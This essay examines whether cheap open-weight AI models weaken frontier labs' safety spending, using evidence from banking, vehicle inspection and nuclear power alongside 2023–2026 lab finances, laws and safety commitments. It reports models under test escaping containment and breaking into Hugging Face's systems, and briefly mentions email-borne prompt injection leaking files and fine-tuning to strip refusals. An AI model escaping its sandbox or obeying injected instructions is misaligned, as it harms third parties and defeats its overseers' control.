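Banking economists call franchise value "charter value". US deposit insurance used to charge every bank the same rate, regardless of its risk. Keeley's *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) tested whether growing competition had reduced charter values and so led banks to buy riskier assets and hold less capital. It found that risk rose as charter values fell.

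*The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd and de Nicoló, 2005) reviewed the later evidence and called it "mixed". It also showed that competition can make banks safer, because a bank with little competition charges higher interest, and its borrowers may then take bigger gambles to repay their loans. AI labs have no obvious equivalent of these borrowers, so this objection applies less to them than to banks.

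Researchers still disagree about how competition affects bank stability. *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, by Havránek and Žigraiová, collected 598 estimates from 31 studies and found that the results depended systematically on how researchers defined competition and stability. Banking research therefore has no settled estimate to apply to AI.

One banking study examines a problem especially similar to the one feared with subsidized AI. *Competition, Risk-Shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies* (Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel, 2010) used 2003 data on more than 5,000 banks in 30 developed countries. When lenders expect the state to rescue a bank, it can borrow more cheaply and so offer savers and borrowers better terms. This reduces its competitors' margins and charter values.

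Gropp and colleagues measured this pressure on each bank by multiplying every competitor's share of the country's banking assets by its probability of a rescue, then adding up the results. If one competitor held 20 percent of the assets and was certain to be rescued, and another held 10 percent and had an even chance, the total would be 25 percent. Banks with a higher total took significantly more risk, and a further test traced the effect to their thinner interest margins. The protected banks did not take more risk unless the state owned them.

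This supports the view that state support leads to thinner margins, and thinner margins to greater risk. But the precedent is imperfect, because the study covers a single year and its rescue probabilities are based on credit ratings and some judgement. A guarantee also lowers a bank's costs on all its business, whereas Chinese subsidies may explain only a small part of the price gap in AI.

### Vehicle inspectors who compete for customers

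In New York, private garages test whether cars meet emissions limits, and the state fixes the price of a test. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the chance of passing by 0.07 percentage points. Since about 7 percent of cars failed, this meant garages passed roughly one more in every 100 cars that should have failed for each additional competitor.

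Several details point to cheating as the cause. Garages that tested only company fleets, and so did not compete for customers, showed no such effect. New garages responded to competition several times as strongly as established ones. Competition also clearly affected test results for cars built before 2001, whose tests were easier to manipulate, but had almost no effect on results for newer cars.

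The effect was much larger in Chile, where many towns had only one inspection company. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) covers more than 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old. After a competitor entered, a vehicle's chance of passing the combined emissions and safety inspection at an existing company rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for emissions alone rose from 90 to about 95 percent, so inspectors rejected about half as many polluting cars. Local air pollution increased by about 20 percent.

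Barahona and colleagues attribute the small effect in New York to the city's many existing competitors. The first rival has most of the effect, and later ones add little. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, which also has several competitors, they found almost no effect. Frontier AI already has several strong companies, so one more free model may change their behaviour less than the Chilean result suggests.

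Researchers found no increase in traffic accidents, perhaps because drivers notice bad brakes and repair them anyway. Drivers have less reason to repair a car that mainly pollutes other people's air.

These studies test the effect of competition for customers rather than falling profits, because the authorities controlled prices in both places. The AI equivalent would be a lab that relaxes its model's refusals because customers would otherwise switch to a more permissive model. A lab could do this even with high margins.

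### Nuclear plants in competitive markets

The strongest counterexample comes from American nuclear power. Around 2000, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs, but the new owners sold electricity at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared how safety changed at the reactors that were sold and at those that were not, which removed the effect of nationwide trends.

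Safety improved at the reactors that changed owners. They had fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes that signalled a malfunction and fewer serious enforcement actions, and workers received less radiation. The individual estimates are noisy because such events are rare, but they show no sign that safety became worse. Earlier research found that these reactors also generated more electricity, by 10 percentage points.

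In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) suggests that both improvements had the same cause. A nuclear plant is expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner loses a lot of profit whenever it stops. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells electricity for $40 per megawatt-hour and saves $10 per megawatt-hour in fuel and other costs when idle. A 30-day shutdown would cost its owner $21.6 million. Maintenance that lowered the chance of such a shutdown by five percentage points would be worth about $1.1 million, before counting the cost of repairs. A utility that could pass its costs on to customers had a weaker reason to pay for such maintenance.

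This result depends on a regulator that can close unsafe plants. Without one, an owner might keep a dangerous reactor running to avoid losing sales. Hausman also warns that the owner of a plant nearing permanent closure may skip repairs, because it has few future profits to protect. Her data cover only ordinary incidents, since catastrophes are too rare to measure. Limited liability means no owner would pay the full cost of a catastrophe.

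The study shows that competition need not harm safety, but it offers little evidence about companies that are losing money, because the reactors earned large operating profits after the sales.

### What decides the outcome, and how AI labs compare

Three conditions explain much of the difference between these industries: whether the company bears the cost of an accident, whether buyers can see how safe the product is, and whether inspectors enforce a minimum safety standard.

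| Industry | Does the company bear the cost? | Can buyers see safety? | Do inspectors enforce a minimum? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large airlines | Mostly | Partly | Yes | No clear effect of lower profits on accidents |
| Small airlines | Mostly | Partly | Yes, but perhaps less tightly | More accidents when profits fell |
| Factories | Partly | Rarely; workers see some dangers | Yes, but companies can cut safety without breaking rules | More injuries when cash was short |
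| Nuclear plants | Yes for outages, not for a catastrophe | No | Strictly | Safety no worse, and probably better, under competition |
| Vehicle inspection | Only if caught | Yes, but many prefer an easy pass | Only in part | More false passes under competition |
| Insured banks | Only up to their capital | Insured savers have little reason to look | Yes, imperfectly | Disputed; more risk where rivals had state support |

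**Labs bear the cost of some failures.** Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came to about $185 million a day, so a fault that takes Claude offline loses the company a lot of money, as a shutdown does for a nuclear plant. But if someone uses a model to attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on people who are not the lab's customers, and the lab bears only part of it through lawsuits and a damaged reputation.

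**Buyers can judge a model's everyday quality much more easily than its rare dangers.** A company soon notices if a coding model deletes files or invents facts. It can't easily tell whether the model would deceive its developers in an unusual situation, and published test results help only partly. Some customers also want fewer safeguards, just as some drivers want a lenient vehicle inspector. These customers can switch to an open-weight model and remove its refusals through further training, which gives closed labs a commercial reason to make their own models refuse less.

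**Inspection is the weakest of the three.** Governments have begun to regulate frontier labs, but the rules let labs design much of their own safety work. Inspectors also lack an agreed measure of catastrophic risk comparable to an emissions limit. In this respect, labs are more like Rose's small airlines, which had more freedom to cut safety, than like nuclear plants. In New York, competition had almost no effect on the cars whose tests were harder to fake, which suggests that the quality of the test matters as well as the existence of a rule.

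## What do AI labs spend on safety, and has the amount followed their profits?

Nobody outside the labs knows how much they spend on safety, so there is only partial evidence on whether the amount follows profits. The best-documented episodes do not fit the idea that investment in safety falls when profits do. OpenAI refused computing power to its most prominent safety team in 2023 and 2024, when the company was growing very fast and free Chinese models were not yet serious rivals. In August 2026 it expanded its safety work, although its losses had grown and it had just cut some prices.

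### Why company accounts do not settle the question

American accounting rules require a company to report what it spends on research and development, but not how much of that went to safety. An auditor would also find such a figure hard to check, because safety work overlaps so much with product development. If an engineer trains a coding model not to delete users' files, a lab could count the engineer's whole salary as safety spending, or none of it.

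Computing power is even harder to divide between safety and other work, because the same processors can serve customers one day and run experiments the next. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only a small share of research computing at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. These estimates don't show how much went to safety, because they divide computing by stage of development, and a safety experiment could fall within the final runs or outside them.

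According to its listing document, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it has a legal duty to balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. Its directors could therefore defend safety spending that lowers profits, but the duty sets no minimum budget. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic played down the dangers of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety in the document, so that it would sound as normal as possible to investors.

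### Counting publications and people

Counting what the labs publish is one substitute for knowing their safety budgets. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. Finke used a Gemini model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else, then fitted a curve to each lab's safety share over time. The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic.

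If the count is right, safety's share of research fell as the labs' fortunes improved. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold in 2025, although OpenAI lost $20.9 billion. But readers of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that Finke had missed Anthropic's separate blog for research on alignment, the work of making AI behave as its developers intend, so some of the decline may not be real. They also objected that labs rarely publish work that improves their best models. If a lab finished ten safety projects and 40 capability projects but published only ten of each, safety would appear to make up half of its research instead of a fifth. Finke acknowledged that the error ranges overlap or nearly do, and that the method gives every publication the same weight.

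Staff counts can also mislead because they depend on team labels. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, had about 25 members left when the company disbanded it in May 2024 (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI moved them to other teams. A count by team name would drop from about 25 to zero, even if some of them continued the same research.

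Resignations are easier to verify. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left that month. Fortune (2024) named eight more safety researchers who had left by late August, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. These departures don't show the net change in safety staff because they leave out new hires.

### What became of OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

When OpenAI founded the Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This is the most specific public commitment of resources to safety that can be checked against any of these measures. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to that amount. The team could ask for more processors between OpenAI's quarterly reviews of computing budgets, but managers routinely turned those requests down. daily.dev's *Sam Altman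 promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 percent. That figure is second-hand but consistent with what Kahn's sources said.

The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or very little until the last year. OpenAI later described it as a commitment to AI safety in general, which would let the company count other teams' work.

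Even on the most generous reading, the pledge would soon have been a small share of OpenAI's computing power, because it covered only what the company had secured by mid-2023. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If the first figure is close to what OpenAI had secured, the pledge amounted to 20,000 processors. That would have been 5 percent of the company's computing power at the end of 2024 and 1.2 percent at the end of 2025. If OpenAI had secured twice as many processors, counting those on order, the share at the end of 2025 would have been 2.4 percent.

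### Is safety large enough to be worth cutting?

A lab's total costs equal its revenue plus its operating loss. By this measure, OpenAI's costs were $34.0 billion in 2025 and Anthropic's were $17.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If each had cut prices by 20 percent and sold the same volume, OpenAI would have lost $2.6 billion of gross profit and Anthropic $3.4 billion. The share of costs spent on safety is unknown, so the table uses three possible values and shows how much of the lost profit a lab could recover by ending all safety work.

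| Safety's share of total costs | OpenAI's safety spending, 2025 | Lost profit recovered | Anthropic's safety spending, third quarter of 2026 | Lost profit recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $0.34 billion | 13 percent | $0.18 billion | 5 percent |
| 5 percent | $1.7 billion | 65 percent | $0.88 billion | 26 percent |
| 10 percent | $3.4 billion | 130 percent | $1.8 billion | 52 percent |

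No lab could cut all of its safety spending and still have a product that works and complies with the law. Suppose safety accounts for 5 percent of a lab's costs, half of that is discretionary, and the lab cuts a third of the discretionary half. Anthropic would save about $150 million in the quarter, or 4 percent of the lost profit. OpenAI would save about $280 million over the year, or 11 percent. Replacing Anthropic's short-term computing with long contracts would save four times as much as its safety cut, at the 14 percent premium assumed earlier.

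Safety spending could still be vulnerable, because a research project is easier to postpone than a lease. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure.

### Processors may be scarcer than money

An ambitious safety team would probably spend less on salaries than on computing. At an assumed $1 million each, 25 researchers would cost $25 million a year. Renting 20,000 processors for a year at $2 an hour each would cost about $350 million.

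That rent understates what a lab gives up for safety research when customers are waiting. At a gross margin of 50 percent, a processor that costs $2 an hour brings in $4 when it serves customers. The lab would record a $2 expense for an hour of safety research but give up $4 of revenue. As with scarce cash, the real cost of safety work depends on the value of the best alternative use, which for processors is highest during a boom.

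Processors were scarce in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI found that the hourly price of renting them had risen about 30 percent that year, and named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely causes. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. When processors are this scarce, even a lab with plenty of money can make its safety researchers wait for them.

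Free models could make computing power easier for safety teams to get. A lab that loses customers to Kimi but cannot cancel its computing contracts has idle processors, and using them for safety research costs almost nothing extra, though the lab might prefer to train its next model on them. This effect on computing power is the opposite of the effect on cash, and the labs' accounts would show neither.

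### Safety changes, revenue and free releases

| Date | Safety at the labs | Business conditions | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI founds the Superalignment team and makes its 20 percent pledge | OpenAI ends the year with 0.2 gigawatts of data centre capacity | Chinese models are not yet a serious rival |
| May to August 2024 | OpenAI disbands the team, and at least ten safety researchers leave | OpenAI's capacity triples during the year | DeepSeek's R1 is still months away |
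| July 2026 | OpenAI's models break into another company's systems during a test | OpenAI has just had a larger quarterly loss, and Anthropic its first operating profit | Moonshot unveils Kimi K3 |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training and expands monitoring | OpenAI has cut the prices of two new models | Alibaba publishes Qwen3.8-Flash |
| September 2026 | OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for its Astra model | OpenAI's quarterly revenue reaches $10.0 billion | DeepSeek cuts a price |
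| November 2026 | Outside assessors begin work inside OpenAI | Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in its IPO | Moonshot publishes Kimi K3.1 Pro |

OpenAI appears most often in this timeline because its changes are the best documented. Its finances should also make it the lab most sensitive to lost revenue.

Leike left OpenAI in 2024, during a period of rapid growth. He said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also resigned, said he had lost trust in the leadership to handle artificial general intelligence responsibly. Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that they were grateful to Leike and would concentrate more on testing the models they were building than on theories about future ones. None of the four blamed low profits or cheap rivals.

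Kahn's sources offered another explanation. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman in November 2023, and after Altman returned, the team no longer had anyone influential enough to argue for its share of processors. Five sources said its problems with computing power worsened after that dispute, although one said they had existed from the beginning.

OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024, so the company was not shrinking its research to save money. It chose to use its processors for other things. A race to release products fits this choice better than thin margins do, and office politics may have contributed. Free Chinese models cannot have been an important cause, because DeepSeek's R1 appeared only in early 2025. Meta was already giving away its Llama models, but neither Leike nor Kahn's sources mentioned them.

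**In August 2026, safety work was growing while losses widened.** In July, models that OpenAI was testing for offensive hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. On August 7, an unreleased model called Astra did so well in internal tests that OpenAI could not rule out a "critical" level of cyber risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for matching safeguards to danger. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cites both events as evidence of growing risk.

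OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. It also paused its largest planned training run. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that a new monitoring system added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered, and that OpenAI said it would not pass this cost on to customers. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was moving resources to safety.

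These decisions came when OpenAI was under financial pressure. CBINEWS's *OpenAI二季度营收增长18%，但亏损加剧* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's operating loss, including pay in shares, rose from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second. Its growth disappointed some shareholders. OpenAI had lowered the prices of its two latest models as business customers became more careful and moved some tasks to cheap Chinese systems. If a shortage of cash reliably led to safety cuts, we would expect to see one in this period.

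The extra cost was probably modest next to those losses. If the monitoring covered a tenth of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026, a 20 percent overhead would add $1 billion over a full year, compared with losses of about $49 billion a year at the second quarter's rate. Delaying a large training run could cost much more, but outsiders can't measure that cost.

Little of this spending was discretionary. Mowshowitz quotes Joshua Saxe, who saw the pause as self-interested, since models that break out of their containers create security problems and legal liability. Mowshowitz mostly agrees but still gives OpenAI credit for acting. He thinks the industry had invested so little in alignment that the neglect was now hurting its business. OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones. The episode is therefore good evidence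 that a lab with heavy losses will pay for safeguards it urgently needs, but much weaker evidence that it will pay for research into dangers that have not yet appeared.

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the rating required stronger safeguards. On November 16, the company announced that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Moonshot had released two strong open-weight models since July, so outside scrutiny grew as competition from free models became stronger.

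### Was it profits, racing or accidents?

Anthropic, by comparison, had far more money. By Mowshowitz's count, it still had most of the $141 billion it had raised by October, and it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Yet when OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. In its listing document, as Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic accepts outside evaluators but rejects slowing development unless the whole industry does the same. It also tells investors there that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to improve its own AI.

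Fear of falling behind can explain that position, but a shortage of cash cannot. Anthropic may also have judged its models safe enough, in which case refusing to pause was not a safety failure. But if lack of money were the main limit on caution, the richer lab should have found it easier to wait.

People inside OpenAI also saw the pace of development as a problem that one company could not solve alone. In August its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for tools that would let labs and countries coordinate. In September he said that no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026). The same day, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every human workday. Pachocki has an interest in seeing rivals slow down too, especially while his own largest training run is on hold.

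The three explanations imply different timing. If profits determine safety spending, labs should cut it after price cuts and bad quarters. If racing does, they should cut it when demand is strong or a rival is close. If accidents do, they should increase it after an accident, regardless of their finances. The events of 2024 fit racing, and those of August 2026 fit a response to an accident. OpenAI's slower revenue growth may have left spare processors that helped in August, but the break-in at Hugging Face is a simpler explanation.

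Profits could still affect safety spending without anyone outside the labs noticing. OpenAI might have hired more alignment researchers in 2026 if it had not had to cut prices. A lab can also shrink a long-term project by leaving vacancies unfilled, which involves no announcement or resignations. Free Chinese models became strong enough to affect prices less than two years ago, and most of the public evidence since then comes from one company that had just had a serious accident.

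Better data could help distinguish between these explanations without revealing trade secrets. Each lab could report quarterly what share of its processor-hours went to safety research, using a common definition. If the share fell at OpenAI after a strong open-weight release but held steady at Google, which can fund its research from other income, lost profits would be a likely cause. If the share fell at both labs, that would suggest racing was the cause.

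## Does cheap AI spread capability without changing safety incentives?

On the opposing view, free models take customers from closed labs, but this matters little for safety because free models change who can use strong AI, while a lab's reasons for safety work come from the law, the courts, customers, founders and investors. Several of these reasons remain strong when margins fall. But they constrain the developers of free models much less, and a closed lab's caution achieves less if someone else offers the same capability without it.

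### Who holds this view

In *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, Frank, a visiting fellow at the Wilson Center, argues for spreading capability. He expects most of AI's economic value to come from applications, and most applications to run on open models. One founder told him that open models had cut his monthly AI bill from $800 to nothing. Frank thinks start-ups will use such savings to pay for computing and better data and to lower their prices.

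Much of the industry agrees with him. In July 2026 dozens of technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Google, signed a letter asking Washington to leave open weights unrestricted, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The debut of Moonshot's Kimi K3 prompted the letter. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI, despite its heavy losses, also signed, but only after the letter's release. Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

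Some signers stood to gain. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) points out that Nvidia benefits when many companies train and run models and none is large enough to design its own chips. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, finds self-interest on every side of the debate.

Frank does not discuss what labs spend on safety. The claim that cheap AI leaves safety incentives unchanged depends on whether each of the labs' reasons for caution would still apply in a long price war.

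### Legal duties

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Illinois will add yearly independent audits from 2028. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them.

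None of these laws excuses a lab because its profits have fallen. But the American fines are small. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The European maximum is 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue from the first nine months of 2026 alone would be $1.0 billion.

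A lab in financial trouble could also legally lower its own standards. California holds a developer to its published framework but lets the developer change it if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change. The law therefore protects reporting and paperwork better than it protects any particular amount of testing.

Most of the Chinese developers fall outside the strictest American rules because the main duties in California and New York apply only above $500 million in annual revenue. MiniMax earned $79 million in 2025 and Zhipu about $100 million, though Alibaba is far above the threshold. The European law has no revenue test. It exempts open models from some documentation requirements, but not from the duties for models that pose "systemic risk". A €15 million fine would be about a fifth of MiniMax's 2025 revenue, a much heavier penalty than 3 percent of revenue would be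 for Anthropic. However, the Commission might not be able to collect it from a company based in Shanghai.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement on AI safety. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the agreement's main steps are for each company to have internal controls over its models, an independent outside auditor to check whether the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. The companies were already doing some of this or had promised to.

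The Accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). He also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). An earlier voluntary framework, agreed between the government and the labs in August, is even harder for outsiders to judge because officials kept the rulebook private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

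A company that breaks the Accord risks embarrassment and perhaps stricter laws later. It could also keep its promise with little effort by hiring a lenient auditor. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of an auditing firm calls the question of who checks the auditors a giant loophole. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she has an interest in stricter rules, but evidence from vehicle inspections supports her concern. Inspectors in Chile and New York passed more cars that should have failed when they had to compete for customers.

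No Chinese developer signed. The Accord does cover some publishers of open weights, since Google, Meta and Nvidia have all released them.

### Lawsuits

A lab's incentive to avoid a lawsuit does not depend on this year's gross margin. If a lab faces a 1 percent chance each year of a $10 billion judgment, removing that risk is worth $100 million a year to it, whether its margin is 60 percent or 30 percent. The incentive weakens only when the lab can't pay the full judgment. A lab with $3 billion to lose would spend at most $30 million a year to remove the same risk.

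Courts have had little time to decide how much labs owe for what their models do. Duball reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". OpenAI faces a class action over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying its models acted autonomously. According to Artzi, Hugging Face itself proposed a $100 million settlement, less than OpenAI earned per day in the third quarter.

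Open-weight developers face less legal risk. When a stranger uses downloaded weights to attack a company, the victim has to find out who ran the model, prove that the developer was at fault and, if the developer is Chinese, collect any damages in China. The MIT licence also disclaims liability, which protects the developer against many of its own users but may not bind a victim who never accepted the licence. Artzi, who depends on open models for his research, concedes that it is useful to have someone to hold responsible when a model breaks into your system.

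### What business customers pay for

Companies pay for models that work reliably, and they will keep doing so in a price war, but this demand can be narrow. Lindy, which sells an AI assistant, moved from Claude Sonnet to DeepSeek's V4 Flash. Frank quotes its advice to other start-ups: "Keep the product reliable", then move work to cheaper models when the evidence allows. Lindy evidently judged that DeepSeek's model was reliable enough. A model's resistance to helping with a cyberattack on someone else would add nothing to Lindy's product.

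Customers do care about attacks on themselves. An AI agent that reads a company's email may come across an attacker's hidden instructions, and could leak the company's files if it obeys them. But customers have to weigh that risk against a large price difference. Suppose a company runs 10,000 tasks a month. At the average costs per task that Artificial Analysis measured in July, it would pay $400 for DeepSeek's most capable model and $27,500 for Claude Fable. If one successful attack would cost $500,000 and the models were otherwise equally good, Fable would be worth the extra money only if it lowered the monthly chance of a successful attack by at least 5.4 percentage points.

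If the attack also cost outsiders $5 million, lowering the risk by only half a percentage point would justify the price for society as a whole. But the company has no reason to count outsiders' losses unless someone can sue it. Customer demand therefore supports much of the everyday safety work that Tsoy's model describes, but very little research into catastrophes.

### Founders and investors

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy responsible practices because good recruits, and sometimes customers, prefer companies that have them. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice brought them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Amodei is not a neutral source,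 but recruits do have bargaining power that doesn't depend on token prices.

His company, Anthropic, took a more costly step on November 30, 2026, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Competition from strong free models, which were already available, did not prevent the pause. But Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion earlier that month, so the pause is weak evidence of what it would do if it were short of money.

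Free models can make such a pause more expensive. Suppose a model cost $3 billion to develop and the lab holds it back for three months. With a 12-month lead, the pause raises the gross profit the lab must earn each month to recover that cost from $250 million to $333 million. With a six-month lead, the pause doubles it from $500 million to $1 billion. But competitors cannot distil a model they cannot use, so the pause may also postpone the copies and cost the lab less than these figures suggest.

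OpenAI's record shows that a company's commitments can change quickly. On September 28 it stopped the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and the next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing progress sometimes meant not training a model at all. Yet Duball cites a New York Times report that staff had raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in and that executives had pressed for faster testing.

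**Investors can keep a safety budget funded, but they have no particular reason to protect it.** In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's revenue covered only 48 percent of its costs, excluding stock compensation, and investors had to cover the rest. If OpenAI had cut prices by 20 percent and sold the same amount, its loss would have grown by 18 percent, from $10.9 billion to $12.9 billion. Investors can absorb that increase if they expect very large profits later. Artzi doubts that they will keep expecting those profits if state-backed open models continue to catch up, because he finds it hard to justify the labs' valuations by their apps and computing services alone.

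| Reason for safety work | Does it survive a fall in margins? | Does it bind open-weight developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duties | Yes, though a lab can lower some of its own standards | In Europe, if the model is capable enough; in California and New York, mainly if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| White House Accord | Only through reputation | Only the American companies that signed |
| Lawsuits | Yes, until the lab cannot pay | Weakly, once other people run the model |
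| Business customers | Yes for reliability, but not for harm to outsiders | Yes for reliability |
| Founders' commitments | While the founders keep control and can afford delays | Only if the founders share them |
| Investors | While they expect large profits later | They fund losses there too, without asking for safety |

### Do free models make AI safer?

Some supporters go further and argue that open models improve safety. Frank expects an open ecosystem to find security holes and safety problems faster than one that treats open models as a threat. Artzi calls open models a lifeline for academic research, including his own.

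Outside researchers can learn things from a model's weights that they cannot learn from a closed lab's paid service, which gives them only the text the model returns. With the weights, they can examine the model's internal calculations, train it further to see how its behaviour changes, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. A closed lab may have withdrawn or altered its model by then.

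This benefit has two limits. Findings from a weaker open model may not apply to the strongest closed ones, and flaws in open models are harder to fix. A closed lab can correct its service for every customer at once, but thousands of people may hold their own copies of an open model, and each has to install the correction. Closed labs can also give outsiders deeper access without publishing anything. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI has a similar programme. These arrangements reach far fewer people than a free download does.

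Another argument is that closed labs cannot beat free models on price, so they will have to compete on trust. This is plausible for sales to banks and hospitals, which lose a great deal when an AI system fails. For lower-value work, the calculation for 10,000 tasks suggests that many buyers would accept some extra risk to themselves. Competing on trust also rewards safety measures that buyers can see, such as certificates and quick fixes, more than research whose results may not matter for a few years.

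### When restraint prevents less harm

The strongest reply to the opposing view is that free models can reduce how much harm a closed lab's safeguards prevent, whatever happens to the lab's margins. Suppose 100 people a year ask a closed model for help with a serious crime, and its safeguards stop 90 of them. With no equally capable alternative, the safeguards prevent 90 attempts, but if 70 of those 90 people switch to a free model that offers the same help, the safeguards prevent only 20. If the safeguards cost $9 million a year (an invented figure), the cost per prevented attempt rises from $100,000 to $450,000. Even a well-intentioned lab with unlimited money might then spend the $9 million on something else.

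This argument applies to misuse and much less to accidents with a lab's own systems. Better containment at OpenAI would have prevented its models from breaking into Hugging Face, whatever models other people could download. A lab still has a selfish reason to make its models refuse dangerous requests, since a victim can sue it if its own model helped. But those refusals protect everyone else less when people can download another model instead.

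Frank doubts that the danger is as large as critics think. Anyone who wants to make a biological weapon also needs skills, equipment and materials, and he would rather tighten controls on those than restrict models. He also argues that foreign open models will remain available even if the United States restricts its own. That is a good argument against restricting American open models, but it supports the reply about restraint, because once a foreign developer has published a capability, a closed lab's refusals will not keep it from determined people.

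Amodei does not think an American ban on Chinese models would help either. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*, he wrote that a ban would shield American companies from competition, but that people with bad intentions are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He prefers mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, The Next Web (2026) reported. He also wants stricter chip controls and action against distillation, which Anthropic believes can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. A longer gap would give closed labs' safeguards more time to prevent harm before a free alternative appeared, and would also benefit Anthropic's business.

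### Clauses about rivals

The leading labs have written a version of this reasoning into their safety policies. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, adds an exception. If another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements. It promises to meet four conditions before or when it does so:

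- confirm that the risks in the world have really changed;
- announce the adjustment publicly;
- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards more protective.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. A strong open-weight release without working safeguards would make the third condition easier to meet, since a closed model adds little risk if everyone can already download the same capability. Almost any safeguard would then meet the fourth condition, because it would be more protective than none.

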